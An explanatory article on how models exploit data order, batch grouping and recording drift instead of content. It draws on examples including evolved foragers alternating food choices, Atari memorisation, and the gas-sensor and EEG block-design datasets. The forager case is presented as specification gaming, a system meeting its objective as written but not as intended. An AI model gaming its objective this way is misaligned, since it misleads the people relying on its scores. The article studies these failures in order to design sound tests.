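# Learning from Data Order and Batch Composition Instead of Content

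## What is there to learn from data besides its content?

In machine learning, a model learns a task from examples. Each example pairs an input (a photograph, a brain recording, a sentence) with a label, the answer the model should give. The model's builders intend it to use the input's content, meaning the information in the input that bears on the task. But examples also reach the model in some order, usually in groups, and people collected them on particular days with particular instruments. If any of this correlates with the label, a model can score well while learning very little about the task. The score then holds only while the order, grouping or recording conditions stay the same, and in real use they usually change.

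### Gradient steps, batches and epochs

A neural network is a long formula with adjustable numbers in it, the weights. A loss function measures how wrong the network's answer to an example is. Training consists of small corrections: the computer works out the gradient, which is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the weights a little the other way. Bottou, Curtis and Nocedal (2016), in *Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning*, write one such step as

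$$w_{k+1} = w_k - \alpha_k \nabla f_{i_k}(w_k)$$

where $w_k$ stands for the current weights, $i_k$ for an example picked at random, $f_{i_k}$ for the loss on that example and $\alpha_k$ for the size of the step. In practice each step averages the gradients of a small group of examples, a batch. One full pass through the training data is an epoch. The textbook chapter *Stochastic and Minibatch Gradient Descent* gives an idea of the scale: a standard image classifier trained on the 1.28 million photographs of the ImageNet collection, for 90 epochs in batches of 256, takes 450,000 steps.

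Data-loading software usually shuffles the data into a new random order at the start of every epoch and cuts it into batches, a method called random reshuffling. For example, each model in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) trained on 200,000 strings of parentheses for five epochs, with a different order each time. The alternative is a fixed order, which repeats the same sequence in every epoch.

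Shuffling imitates independent draws from a single distribution, the "i.i.d." (independent and identically distributed) assumption behind most of the theory. The theory relies on this assumption partly because the gradient of a randomly drawn example equals, on average, the gradient over the whole data set, so the errors of single steps tend to cancel. If a model trains on all the cats and then all the dogs, thousands of steps in a row push the weights towards "cat".

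The other reason concerns how far anyone can trust a score. For a predictor chosen before anyone looks at the $n$ examples that test it, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees with probability $1-\eta$ that

$$|R - R_n| \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2n}\log\tfrac{2}{\eta}}$$

where $R_n$ is the error rate on those examples and $R$ the true one. With 10,000 independent examples and 95% confidence, the margin is about 1.4 percentage points. Now suppose the 10,000 examples are really 100 recordings with 100 copies of each. Then $n$ is 100, and the honest margin is 13.6 points. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) warns that with dependent data the measured error may approach the true one more slowly than the theorems promise, or never.

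Sources disagree about how often the assumption of independent samples holds. The *Lecture notes* (2026) on Gaussian processes and feature learning take independence to mean that the measurement process creates no spurious correlations between samples, and call this reasonable for a clean, well-curated data set. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, think the assumption is rarely justified in real-world settings and quote another writer who called it "the big lie in machine learning". The second view seems closer to the truth for data from instruments and living subjects, because cleaning removes duplicates and wrong labels but not the resemblance between two recordings made a minute apart.

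### When the order predicts the label

The exact condition for an uninformative order is a bit weaker than independence. A sequence is exchangeable if its joint probability is the same under every reordering:

$$P(Z_1, \ldots, Z_n) = P(Z_{\sigma(1)}, \ldots, Z_{\sigma(n)}) \quad \text{for every permutation } \sigma.$$

Here each $Z_i$ is an input together with its label. Independent draws are exchangeable. The cards of a well-shuffled deck are also exchangeable, but they aren't independent, because an ace on top makes the next card less likely to be an ace. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) explain in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* that the elements of an exchangeable sequence are identically distributed but may depend on one another.

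An order cue is anything about an example's place in a sequence that helps predict its label. *UNMASK* (2026), a study of text classifiers, supplies a definition that carries over directly. An attribute $A$ has a spurious correlation with the label $Y$ when

$$P(Y=y \mid A=a) \neq P(Y=y).$$

Let $A$ be the example's position, or the labels of its neighbours. An order cue exists exactly when the inequality holds, which is to say when somebody who never sees the input can predict the label better than its base rate allows. ("Better" means better probabilities. If 90% of all patients are healthy and 80% of those seen on Mondays are, the day is informative, but "healthy" remains the best guess every day.)

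A sequence has six photographs, three of cats (C) and three of dogs (D). Someone who always answers "cat" gets three right. The table gives the expected scores of two guessers who know how the sequence was built but never look at the photographs. Beyond that, one knows only each photograph's position, while the other knows only the previous label and tosses a coin for the first photograph.

| Sequence | Position only | Previous label only |
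|---|---|---|
| C D C D C D | 6 | 5.5 |
| C C C D D D | 6 | 4.5 |
| Random shuffle | 3 | 3.5 |

The last row is correct, even though knowing the position doesn't help after a shuffle. After a cat, two cats and three dogs remain, so "dog" is right three times in five. A guesser who remembers every label so far, and always names the animal with more copies left, does better still, averaging 4.1 out of 6. Diaconis, Graham and Spiro (2020), in *Guessing about Guessing*, analyse games of this kind and trace some of the interest in them to clinical trials. Suppose half of $2m$ patients are to get each of two treatments, in a random order that the physician doesn't know. A physician who can tell from the outcomes which treatment each earlier patient received can guess the next one better than chance, and might then turn away sicker patients when the favoured treatment is unlikely to be next. The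 statisticians Blackwell and Hodges showed that the best guesser is right about $m + \tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{\pi m} - \tfrac{1}{2}$ times on average.

For 10,000 examples, that comes to roughly 5,062 correct guesses instead of 5,000, which hardly matters, but for six examples the difference matters a good deal. *Conformal Quantile Regression for Neural Probabilistic Constitutive Modeling* (2026) states informally that the ordering of samples carries no information under exchangeability. This is right about position but only approximately right about neighbours, and the approximation is worst for short, exactly balanced sequences. Removing the neighbour cue altogether requires independence.

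### Four routes into the model

An order cue in the data is harmless if it never reaches the model. An ordinary image classifier receives an image's pixels but not its position in the sequence, so it's not obvious how it could detect that the previous picture was a cat. Information about order or grouping can reach a model in four ways.

Some models carry memory from one example to the next. A recurrent network keeps an internal state that each input changes, and a language model can use everything in its prompt. Such a model can play the guessing games above directly. For example, a simulated forager that meets two kinds of food in strict alternation could do well by alternating its response and ignoring the food.

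Other networks contain layers that mix the examples of a batch. The best known is batch normalisation, which rescales each value by the mean and spread of that value across the batch, so the output for one photograph depends on the other photographs in the batch. Batch composition, meaning which examples are grouped together, therefore matters in these networks. If all the photographs in a batch show the same animal, the whole batch is better evidence about each label than any one blurry photograph.

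The succession of weight updates needs neither memory nor mixing. Suppose a model has a single weight $w$, starting at 0. Example A pulls it towards 1, with loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(w-1)^2$, and example B pulls it towards −1, with loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(w+1)^2$. With a step size of 0.5, training on A and then B takes the weight to 0.5 and on to −0.25. Training on B and then A ends at +0.25. The examples are the same and the results differ, with the last example having the larger say. For a network with many weights, LeDoux (2026), in *The Order Is The Message*, starts from the standard approximation

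$$\nabla L_B(w - \eta \nabla L_A(w)) \approx \nabla L_B(w) - \eta H_B(w)\nabla L_A(w),$$

in which $\eta$ is the step size and $H_B$ the matrix of second derivatives of the loss on B. The last term is there only because A came first. Over many steps in random order these terms point every which way, and their sum grows like the square root of the number of steps. If the order makes them point the same way, the sum grows in proportion to the number of steps. Note that the order need not predict any label for this to happen. It changes the weights, and the changed weights go with the model wherever people use it.

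Drift is the hardest of the four to remove because it is part of the recorded inputs. A sensor warms up, a volunteer gets tired, or the light in the room changes over an afternoon, so recordings made close together in time share a faint signature. If the experimenter recorded all the examples of one class in the morning and all those of the other after lunch (a block design), the signature indicates when a recording was made and therefore its label. Shuffling the files afterwards doesn't remove the signatures, because it changes only the order in which the model receives the recordings.

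The same thing happens with place instead of time. Geirhos and colleagues describe a model that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example by a metal token visible on the scan, and could make decent predictions largely from each hospital's pneumonia rate. It did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals.

### Shortcuts, and why a test set can miss them

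The pneumonia model had found a shortcut, meaning a rule that works on the training and test data but not on the intended task. Geirhos and colleagues illustrate this with a small network trained to tell drawings of stars from drawings of moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were always at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same layout. When the stars and moons appeared elsewhere, its performance fell to random guessing because it had learned location and ignored shape.

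*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) gives a stricter definition. It splits the input into a core part and a spurious part. During training, the spurious part carries information about the answer that the core part lacks, but in deployment it carries none. This fits drift well, where a noisy recording and a clear time signature together predict more than the recording alone. But it is too narrow as a general definition, because a network can use a cue instead of the content even when the cue adds nothing to it. A star's shape is enough to identify it, so its location adds no information, yet the network used location.

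The rule a network learns depends partly on how reliable the cue is. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) varied the correlation between a shortcut and the true label and found that networks learned the shortcut more easily when the correlation was stronger. This is a problem for experiments that use strict alternation or record each class in a single block, because the correlation in those designs is perfect.

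The usual safeguard is to hold back a random part of the data and test on it. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) describes this split as the "one simple trick" on which machine learning depends. It works well against memorisation, since a model that has merely stored its training answers fails on new examples. It is nearly useless against shortcuts, because a random split copies the regularities of the data into both halves. If somebody recorded cats in the morning and dogs in the afternoon, the held-back cats were also recorded in the morning. If the test sequence alternates like the training sequence, a model that relies on the alternation scores as well as it did before. The same is true of batches put together in the same way. The score may accurately estimate how the model will do on more data of this kind, but that is not what people want to know. In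 the star and moon example, at least three rules pass the random test (shape, location, and a count of white pixels, because the moons are smaller), and no number of further images with the same layout will separate them.

A test in which the cue and the content disagree can separate them. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) uses such a test on robot models that should follow spoken or written instructions. In training, task A always came with visual cue A and task B with cue B. The test pairs task A with cue B and counts how often the robot attempts task B. The parentheses experiments work on the same principle. Their test strings contain as many opening as closing brackets but don't nest properly, so a model that checks nesting rejects them all and a model that only counts brackets accepts them all. The same method works for order cues. If the alternation of the six photographs starts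 with a dog, a model that goes by position gets none right, one that goes by the previous label does as well as before, and one that uses the photographs themselves should also do as well as before.

### Order that belongs to the task

Learning from order can be legitimate. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" contain the same words, and a useful model must be able to tell them apart. *Rethinking Bivariate Causal Discovery Through the Lens of Exchangeability* (2025) points out that time series aren't exchangeable, because the order of the samples is central to modelling them.

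The word order in the sentence is part of the content of a single example, whereas the problem with the alternating photographs comes from the order of separate examples. This distinction covers most cases, but order between examples can also be legitimate evidence. Yesterday's rain helps predict today's, and a forecaster can fairly use it even though each day is a separate example. Such a relation is fair to use if it belongs to the task and will still be there when people use the model. A forecaster will know the previous day's weather, but a vet won't see cats and dogs in strict alternation. Information about the answer that reaches a model in training or testing but will be missing in use is usually called leakage. The same fact, such as the previous label, can be leakage in one application and ordinary evidence in another.

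A teacher can also choose the order deliberately. Curriculum learning, which Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2009, presents easy examples before hard ones. The trained model doesn't receive the training sequence as input, so the order can help only through its effect on the weights. LeDoux goes further and argues that the field adopted shuffling because it makes the proofs work and training predictable, without ever showing that it is the best way to learn. A child, by comparison, hears a sentence about an object, sees the object, and then hears another sentence about it. The analogy doesn't establish that networks would benefit from a similar order, but it is fair to say that random order was a safe and sufficient choice, not necessarily the best one.

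## Can a model with memory succeed by following the sequence and ignoring the input?

It can, and the best-known case comes from an experiment on memory. Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune studied how a neural network can learn a new skill without losing an old one. They evolved small networks, each controlling a simulated forager. In every generation, a program copied the networks whose foragers had eaten best and made random changes to the copies. A forager met the same few objects several times in its life and chose each time whether to eat. It was rewarded for eating food and punished for eating poison. The program reassigned which objects were edible in each generation, so evolution couldn't build the answers into the wiring, and each forager had to learn them from experience.

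*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes some networks that did very well although they had almost no connections and ignored most of their sensory input. Food and poison always alternated, and these networks had evolved to reverse their most recent reward, so they ate every other object regardless of what it was. The experimenters solved the problem by putting the objects in random order.

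A very simple rule is enough to succeed this way. In the published version of the experiment, a forager received feedback only when it ate something, so it can follow the sequence by eating unless it has just received a reward. If the sequence starts with food, the forager eats, receives a reward, skips the poison, receives nothing, and eats again. If the sequence starts with poison, the forager makes one mistake, eats the food that follows, and makes no more mistakes. Over a life of 120 objects, it gets at least 119 right.

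The story became a stock example in collections of AI systems that meet an objective as written but not as intended, such as the master list that the post *Specification gaming examples in AI* introduced. *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills* (Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune, 2015) describes a network with ten inputs: one for each of four summer foods, one for each of four winter foods, and one each for reward and punishment. The popular retelling wrongly says that the networks sort pictures of mushrooms. The foragers in the 2015 paper met their food in random order, so the alternation must belong to an earlier version of the experiment, although the retelling places the failure in that paper. The evidence for the failure is an anecdote that gives neither scores nor the number of runs, but all three experimenters are among the authors who vouch for it.

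### Counting what remains

Random order removes the alternation, but counting still helps, as it did with the six shuffled photographs. In the published design, each season offers four items, two nutritious and two poisonous, and the forager meets each of them once a day. Consider a predictor that never sees an item but learns the correct label after each guess. Its first guess of the day is a coin toss. If the first item was food, one food and two poisons remain, so "poison" is right two times in three. The first two items have the same label one time in three, which makes the third guess certain. Otherwise one item of each type remains, and the third guess is a coin toss. Together that gives 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3. The last item is always certain. On average, the share of correct guesses is

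$$\frac{1}{4}\left(\frac12+\frac23+\frac23+1\right)=\frac{17}{24}\approx 70.8\%.$$

Medical statisticians know this figure from clinical trials, which often assign patients to two treatments in balanced blocks of four. In *A roadmap to using randomization in clinical trials*, Berger, Bour and colleagues (2021) report that someone who keeps count of earlier assignments can guess the next one correctly 20.8 percentage points more often than by tossing a coin. A third of the assignments are completely predictable. *Blocked Randomization with Randomly Selected Block Sizes* describes one remedy, which is to vary the block size and keep it secret. Berger and colleagues consider varied blocks still quite predictable. They favour rules such as the "big stick" design, which assigns each patient by coin toss unless one group is already ahead by a set number, in which case the patient joins the smaller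 group. If that number is two, the guesser's advantage falls to 12.5 points.

The foragers had a harder task than the predictor, because a forager that ignores an item never finds out what it was. A forager that doesn't look at the items does best by eating until it has found the day's two nutritious items and then ignoring the rest. Each poison is equally likely to come before the first nutritious item, between the two or after the second, so the forager eats 4/3 poisons a day on average. It makes no other mistakes, so it scores 66.7%.

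This is a better baseline for the published results than chance. On Ellefsen and colleagues' scale, a forager that eats everything scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. Their best type of network, which evolved under a penalty for every connection, reached a median of 0.94, and the type without the penalty reached 0.78. Counting alone can't explain either score. But the researchers also evolved networks without neuromodulation, a mechanism that lets a network switch learning on and off at particular connections, and these scored only 0.72 and 0.70. Those scores suggest modest learning when compared with 0.5, but very little when compared with the 0.667 from counting, which agrees with the researchers' own judgement that these networks didn't learn much. Nothing suggests that any of them counted, but a score of 0.70 isn't high enough to rule it out.

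The remaining cue comes from balancing the labels within each day. Drawing each label independently would remove it, but would occasionally produce a day with four poisons. Balancing the labels over a whole season of 20 items would be a compromise. The predictor that sees every past label would then be right 61.7% of the time.

### Animals that alternate

Psychologists ran into the same difficulty with live animals. In a typical experiment, an animal chooses between two pictures, and the experimenter varies which side the correct one is on. Gellermann (1933), in *Chance orders of alternating stimuli in visual discrimination experiments*, noted that subjects in such experiments often fall into habits of alternation. If the correct side happens to alternate too, an animal can score well without looking at the pictures. Gellermann therefore listed 44 series of ten trials that met five conditions:

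- Both sides are correct equally often.
- The same side is never correct more than three times in a row.
- Each half of the series has at least two trials of each type.
- The correct side changes at most five times.
- An animal that switches sides after every trial, or after every second trial, gets about half the trials right.

These precautions matter because sessions are short, sometimes only ten trials. *PyGellermann* (Jadoul, Duengen and Ravignani, 2023) gives the example of the random series ABBBABAAAB, in which an animal that alternates between A and B, starting with A, is right eight times out of ten. Experimenters often accept 70% correct over several sessions in a row as proof that an animal has learned the task.

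The conditions that stop an animal from succeeding by alternating also make the series more predictable for a learner that can work them out, a paradox that Jadoul and colleagues acknowledge. Ten coin tosses carry ten bits of uncertainty, while a random choice among 44 series carries only $\log_2 44 \approx 5.46$ bits. If the best guess on a trial is wrong with probability $p$, the outcome carries at least $2p$ bits of uncertainty. Somebody who knows the list, sees the outcome of each trial and always makes the best guess therefore averages at most 2.73 mistakes in ten trials and scores at least 72.7%, which is above the usual 70% mark. A mouse is unlikely to memorise 44 series, but a recurrent network that trains on thousands of sessions might well do so.

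Herrera and Treviño (2015), in *Undesirable Choice Biases with Small Differences in the Spatial Structure*, criticise the series on other grounds. They simulated a chooser that never sees the pictures and favours whichever side was recently rewarded. They gave it either fully random series or series in which no side was correct more than three times in a row. The restricted series contained fewer long runs, as intended, but also more alternation. For most of the settings tested, the chooser still made more runs of choices to one side with the restricted series than with the random ones. For some settings, its rewards also fell 2–3% below chance, presumably because a side that has just been rewarded is less likely to be rewarded again when the series alternates.

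This objection is weaker than it may seem, because the chooser is a formula and the restricted series met only one of Gellermann's five conditions. In their own simulations, Jadoul and colleagues found that full Gellermann series protect fairly well against an animal that stays after a win and switches after a loss. Researchers still use the series, and Jadoul and colleagues see no consensus on a better solution, though they prefer to run more trials if the animal is patient enough. Long random series tend to be nearly balanced anyway, so Gellermann's conditions matter less for them.

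### Playing Atari without looking at the screen

A video game has no labels, but the number of moves so far can serve as an order cue. If the game always unfolds the same way, a player can memorise what to do at each move and then play without looking at the screen. Engineers call this open-loop control. It worked in the original version of the Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of Atari 2600 games that researchers use to test learning programs, because each game began in the same state and the same joystick moves always led to the same outcome.

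*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) examines the Brute, a program designed to exploit determinism in games. The Brute keeps a tree of all the histories it has tried, follows the best one found so far, and occasionally makes a random move to look for a better one. In a deterministic game, a move made in a given situation always has the same result, so the Brute only needs to try it once. The tree stores screens as well as moves, but the screens add no information because the moves determine them. A 2015 study reported that the Brute outscored the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

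Machado and colleagues proposed a small change to the environment, which they call sticky actions. If the player chooses action $a$ at step $t$, the game executes

$$A_t = \begin{cases} a & \text{with probability } 1-\varsigma,\\ A_{t-1} & \text{with probability } \varsigma, \end{cases}$$

where $A_{t-1}$ is the action it executed one step earlier. They set the stickiness $\varsigma$ to 0.25. A memorised sequence that changes action 20 times then has about a 0.3% chance of running exactly as rehearsed. A player that watches the screen can correct a slip a moment later.

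The table compares the Brute with DQN, a neural network that chooses its moves from recent screens. Both programs played for 50 million frames, and the scores are averages over the last 100 games of training.

| Game | Brute, deterministic | Brute, sticky | DQN, deterministic | DQN, sticky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
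| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

With sticky actions, the Brute lost 96% of its score on Asterix and 90% on Space Invaders, while DQN's scores barely moved. Even without them, the Brute beat DQN on only two of these five games. The figure of 45 out of 55 comes from a different evaluation protocol and an older set of rivals, so it doesn't show that memorisation was generally the better strategy. The more serious problem was that no one could tell the two kinds of program apart from a high score on the deterministic games.

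Researchers had already tried starting each game with a random number of idle moves, or from a random point in a human player's game. Everything after the start was still deterministic, so programs like the Brute still did well, because they need only one memorised sequence for each starting point. Another remedy, replacing some of the player's actions with random ones, disturbs the whole game but can also hurt a competent player. In Q\*bert, for example, a single wrong jump can send the character off the edge of a pyramid. With sticky actions, the player can usually cancel a move before it does any harm.

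Researchers adopted sticky actions quickly. *Dopamine* (2018) presents a software framework for this kind of research that turns them on by default. In that paper, they typically lowered scores, but the stronger of two learning programs still scored higher. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) uses a stickiness of 0.25 in all its experiments. The version 5 Atari games in Gymnasium, a widely used library, have the same default, so researchers who want a deterministic game now have to turn stickiness off.

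### New labels for every episode

Meta-learning can fail in the opposite way, when a model ignores a sequence it should use. A meta-learner trains on many small tasks, called episodes, so that it can later learn a new task from a few examples. In *Meta-Learning with Memory-Augmented Neural Networks* (2016), Santoro and colleagues trained networks with memory on sequences of handwritten characters. With each character, the network received the correct label of the previous one. It had to guess the current label, receive the answer one step later, and remember it in case the same character came back.

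If a character had the label 3 in every episode, the network could gradually store that pairing in its weights and would never need to consult the earlier examples. It would score well on the training characters but fail on a new alphabet, where the labels in the sequence are the only source of the answer. Santoro and colleagues therefore reassigned the labels at random in every episode. The same character might be 3 in one episode and 1 in the next, so the network can't rely on a fixed pairing and has to use its memory.

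Yin and colleagues, in *Meta-Learning without Memorization* (2020), explain that this failure can occur when a single fixed function can solve all the training tasks without using the examples that come with each task. Reassigning labels works for classification because the labels are arbitrary names, but it is harder to apply when the answer is a meaningful quantity. In one of their tasks, a network estimates how far an object has turned from a reference position that differs from object to object. The network can memorise the reference position of every training object and then fail on a new one. Their remedy is a penalty that limits how much information the network can store about the training tasks, which encourages it to use the examples.

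Tasks of this kind, known as few-shot classification, still usually use random labels, but the order of the examples needs to be random too. Ellefsen and his colleagues effectively reassigned the labels by changing which objects were edible in every generation. This kept evolution from storing the answers in the wiring, but food and poison still alternated. A language model that reads labelled examples in a prompt can encounter a similar pattern, even if the labels are new to it.

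Reassigning labels doesn't entirely remove the counting cue. If an episode has five characters with five different labels, a network that recognises a character as new can rule out the labels it has already seen. Its chance of guessing right is 1/5 for the first new character, 1/4 for the second, and so on up to certainty for the fifth, an average of 45.7%. The network must look at the characters to tell that they are new, but it doesn't need to know which label belongs to which character. Accuracy on first appearances should therefore be compared with 45.7%, not with the 20% expected from blind guessing.

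## Can the way data was collected give away the label?

The foragers and the Brute had to keep track of a sequence. A model that sees one example at a time can't do that, but it can still infer the label from when an example was recorded if drift has left a trace of the time in each recording and a block design ties the time to the label.

One can write a recording made at time $t$ as

$$x(t) = s_{y(t)} + d(t) + \varepsilon$$

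where $y(t)$ is the class the experimenter presented at that time, $s_{y(t)}$ the sensor's response to the class, $d(t)$ the drift and $\varepsilon$ random noise. Suppose the sensor is useless and doesn't respond to the classes at all, so that $s$ is always zero, but its reading climbs by 0.1 units a minute. If the experimenter records class A for ten minutes and then class B for ten minutes, all the A readings lie below 1 and all the B readings above it, give or take the noise. A model that compares the reading with 1 gets nearly everything right. If the experimenter mixes the classes at random, the reading climbs just as before, but high readings come from A as often as from B. Drift is then only a nuisance.

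Real drift can change direction, so a single sensor may return to an earlier value. An array of many sensors rarely returns to the same combination of values, so its readings are a better indication of when a recording was made. After a random split, the model only has to find the training recordings most similar to a test recording, which are likely to have been made at about the same time.

### Ten gases in a wind tunnel

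The clearest case comes from artificial olfaction, which tries to identify gases with electronic sensors. Metal oxide sensors are cheap and change their electrical resistance when gas reaches them. Each sensor responds to many gases, so engineers combine several and train a classifier on the pattern of their responses. Their readings also drift as the sensor surfaces age, residues of earlier gases build up, and the humidity and temperature change.

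In 2013, Alexander Vergara and colleagues published 18,000 recordings of ten gases, made with 72 metal oxide sensors in a wind tunnel over 16 months. The collection became a standard benchmark. *Drift in a Popular Metal Oxide Sensor Dataset Reveals Limitations* (Dennler, Rastogi et al., 2021) plotted the recording times from the file names. The plot showed that the experimenters had measured the gases in separate batches, often weeks apart, and had never alternated them from trial to trial. A reader of the original description could easily have concluded that they chose the gas at random each time.

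Each recording lasts 260 seconds, and the gas enters the tunnel after 20 seconds. Dennler and colleagues trained a simple classifier on short slices of the recordings from a random 80% of the trials and tested it on the rest. From the first 0.1 seconds of a trial, before any gas had entered the tunnel, the classifier predicted the gas correctly 94.3% of the time, compared with about 10% for guessing. It was therefore identifying the recording session.

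Engineers usually correct for drift by subtracting the reading at the start of each trial. This reduced accuracy in the first slice to chance, because the subtraction leaves nothing in that slice. But five seconds into the trial, 15 seconds before the gas was released, accuracy was again clearly above chance. The sensors also drift a little within each trial, in ways that differ between sessions. After about 40 seconds, when the gas had presumably reached the sensors, the classifier was almost always right with or without the correction. Some of this accuracy may come from the sensors' response to the gas, but it is impossible to tell how much from the full data set.

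Dennler and colleagues then looked for a cleaner subset. They kept three gases that Vergara's team had measured close together in time (methanol, ethylene and butanol), dropped the sensor type that drifted most, and used a less affected part of the array. Without the correction, accuracy was about 75% before the gas was released and hardly changed afterwards, so the gas made almost no difference to accuracy. With the correction, accuracy stayed close to the chance level of 33.3% until the release and then rose to slightly above 60%, as it should in a sound experiment.

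The chosen sensors stood slightly to the side of the gas plume and probably received less gas, so the 60% isn't an estimate of what the full array can do. Still, telling three gases apart should be easier than telling ten apart, and it went much worse. Dennler and colleagues list 17 publications that tested gas classifiers on the data and very probably overestimate their accuracy. They didn't rerun those methods, so the size of each error is unknown. The recordings remain useful for other purposes, such as estimating the distance to a gas source. Vergara's team deserves credit for sharing the raw data and the recording times, which is unusual in the field and made it possible to find the problem.

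### Forty classes of pictures

A similar finding about brain recordings led to a long dispute. Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltages on the scalp through dozens of electrodes. The signals are weak and noisy, and they drift over time. In 2017, *Deep Learning Human Mind for Automated Visual Classification*, by Concetto Spampinato and colleagues, reported that a recurrent network could identify what kind of picture a person was looking at from half a second of EEG.

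Six volunteers viewed 2,000 photographs from ImageNet, 50 from each of 40 classes. The experimenters used a block design, showing all 50 photographs of one class in a row, for half a second each, then a blank screen for ten seconds before the next class. The volunteers could rest after every ten classes. The network named the right class in 82.9% of the test trials, compared with 2.5% for guessing. The best earlier result the paper cites was 29%, for at most 12 classes.

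Spampinato and colleagues assigned 80% of the photographs to training, 10% to validation and 10% to testing. A typical block therefore had about 40 training trials and five test trials, and most test trials came within a second of a training trial with the same label. An order-only baseline is a predictor that receives an example's position, time or group but never its content. Given the time of each trial, such a baseline could copy the label of the nearest training trial and classify nearly every test trial correctly. So if the network could infer a trial's time from the EEG, its high accuracy isn't evidence that it decoded what the subjects saw.

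### The critics' experiments

Li, Johansen and colleagues (2018) concluded in *Training on the test set?* that the way data was collected could give away the label. When they ran the released code on the released data, they got 93.7% accuracy, which was higher than the published figure. Accuracy was still 92.9% when they gave the network a single random instant from each trial. The brain's response to a picture unfolds over hundreds of milliseconds, so one random instant should reveal little about it, but it is enough to read off a slowly changing background level.

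They then held out whole blocks. Each volunteer had seen each class in only one block, so this meant training on five people and testing on the sixth. Five types of classifier scored between 2.4% and 3.5%, close to chance. This result is weaker evidence than it looks, because EEG differs a lot from person to person. A classifier that had learned real responses to pictures would also fail the test if those responses were specific to each person.

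Li and colleagues avoided that difficulty by making new recordings. They showed a volunteer the same 2,000 photographs twice, once in blocks of a single class and once in blocks that mixed the classes at random. They also relabelled every trial from the mixed blocks with its block number. These labels have nothing to do with what the volunteer saw, so a classifier can predict them only from signs of when each trial was recorded.

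The same laboratory later repeated the work with more people. The table averages results from the six volunteers whom *Confounds in the Data* (Ahmed, Wilbur and colleagues, 2022) lists individually. The support vector machine is a standard classifier not designed specifically for time series, and EEG-ChannelNet is a newer network from Spampinato's group. "Filtered" means the researchers removed slow changes, below 14 cycles per second (Hz), and very fast ones.

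| Classifier and signal | Single-class blocks | Mixed blocks, true labels | Mixed blocks, block numbers as labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine, unfiltered | 100.0% | 3.1% | 100.0% |
| EEG-ChannelNet, unfiltered | 95.3% | 2.3% | 94.1% |
| Convolutional network, filtered | 53.4% | 2.5% | 53.3% |
| EEG-ChannelNet, filtered | 6.2% | 2.3% | 6.5% |

In each row, the classifier did as well with meaningless labels as with real classes in blocks, and it was close to chance when the classes were mixed. So the block explains essentially all of the accuracy in these recordings. Filtering reduces the problem, but the convolutional network still recognised the block more than half the time after filtering, presumably because the strength of the fast rhythms also changes slowly over a session.

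The original study described a filter that the researchers hadn't applied. They told Li and colleagues by email that the description was a misprint. When Li and colleagues removed the slow components from the original data, the original network's accuracy fell from about 93% to about 30%.

The 2017 study also trained an image classifier to imitate the brain-derived signals, and presented this as a way to transfer human visual abilities to machines. Li and colleagues replaced the brain signals with random numbers that were similar for pictures of the same class. Imitating these numbers worked as well or better, so any improvement in the classifier did not require brain signals.

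### The reply from Spampinato's group

In *Correct block-design experiments mitigate temporal correlation bias in EEG classification*, Palazzo, Spampinato and colleagues (2020) agreed that slow drift had inflated the 82.9% accuracy because the network had worked on unfiltered signals. They rejected the claim that the result reflected nothing else. When they kept only the band from 55 to 95 Hz, the original network scored 21.8% and EEG-ChannelNet scored 48.8%. They thought slow drift was unlikely to contaminate activity this fast, and they cited research that links the band to attention and perception.

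They supported this with a test on the blank screens. If a network classifies recordings by when they were made, it should assign the blank interval between two blocks to the class shown just before or just after it. Two of the 40 classes therefore count as correct, so chance is 5%. Four networks, each tested on two frequency bands, scored between 3.8% and 9.1%.

This counts against a very strong form of the drift explanation. But six of the eight scores were above 5%, and a blank screen differs from a stream of pictures that change twice a second. A network that learned to recognise a block from signals recorded during the stream may fail on signals recorded outside the stream, even if it never used the content of the pictures.

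Palazzo and colleagues also had objections to the way their critics had worked:

- The critics recorded for over 23 minutes without reporting any breaks, while the original sessions lasted only a few minutes. A bored volunteer stops attending to the pictures, and the recording then contains little except drift.
- The critics didn't report using an eye tracker to check that the volunteers were looking at the screen.
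- They trained a separate classifier for each person. Pooling all six people should make drift less useful, since it differs between people, and so force a network to find what they have in common.

To support this, the group made its own recordings with mixed classes in a single session of about 11.5 minutes. Accuracy with the true labels was again at chance, which the group attributed to the random design itself. With block numbers as labels, accuracy was between 5.1% and 11.4%, far below the critics' 53%. The group could reproduce the critics' pattern only by adding an artificial drift to its data.

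The objection about breaks is reasonable and may explain why drift was so strong in the critics' recordings, but it doesn't show that the original data were free of drift. In another frequency band, 14 to 70 Hz, the group itself reported that EEG-ChannelNet, with data pooled across volunteers, scored 40.5% on real classes in blocks and 15.8% on meaningless block numbers. Drift was thus still detectable after filtering, even in recordings made by the data's defenders. The remaining gap of about 25 points could come from the pictures or from other differences between the two experiments, such as the number of trials (the mixed recordings had half as many) or the volunteers' state of mind after seeing 50 pianos in a row.

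### Forty thousand pictures in random order

If mixed classes gave chance results because there was too little data, more data should help. In *Object classification from randomized EEG trials*, Ahmed, Wilbur and colleagues (2020) showed one volunteer 40,000 photographs, 1,000 from each of 40 classes, over ten sessions totalling more than sixty hours. Each run of 400 photographs contained exactly ten of each class in random order. The best classifier reached 5.1% accuracy, the support vector machine 5.0%, and the type of network used in 2017 only 2.2%.

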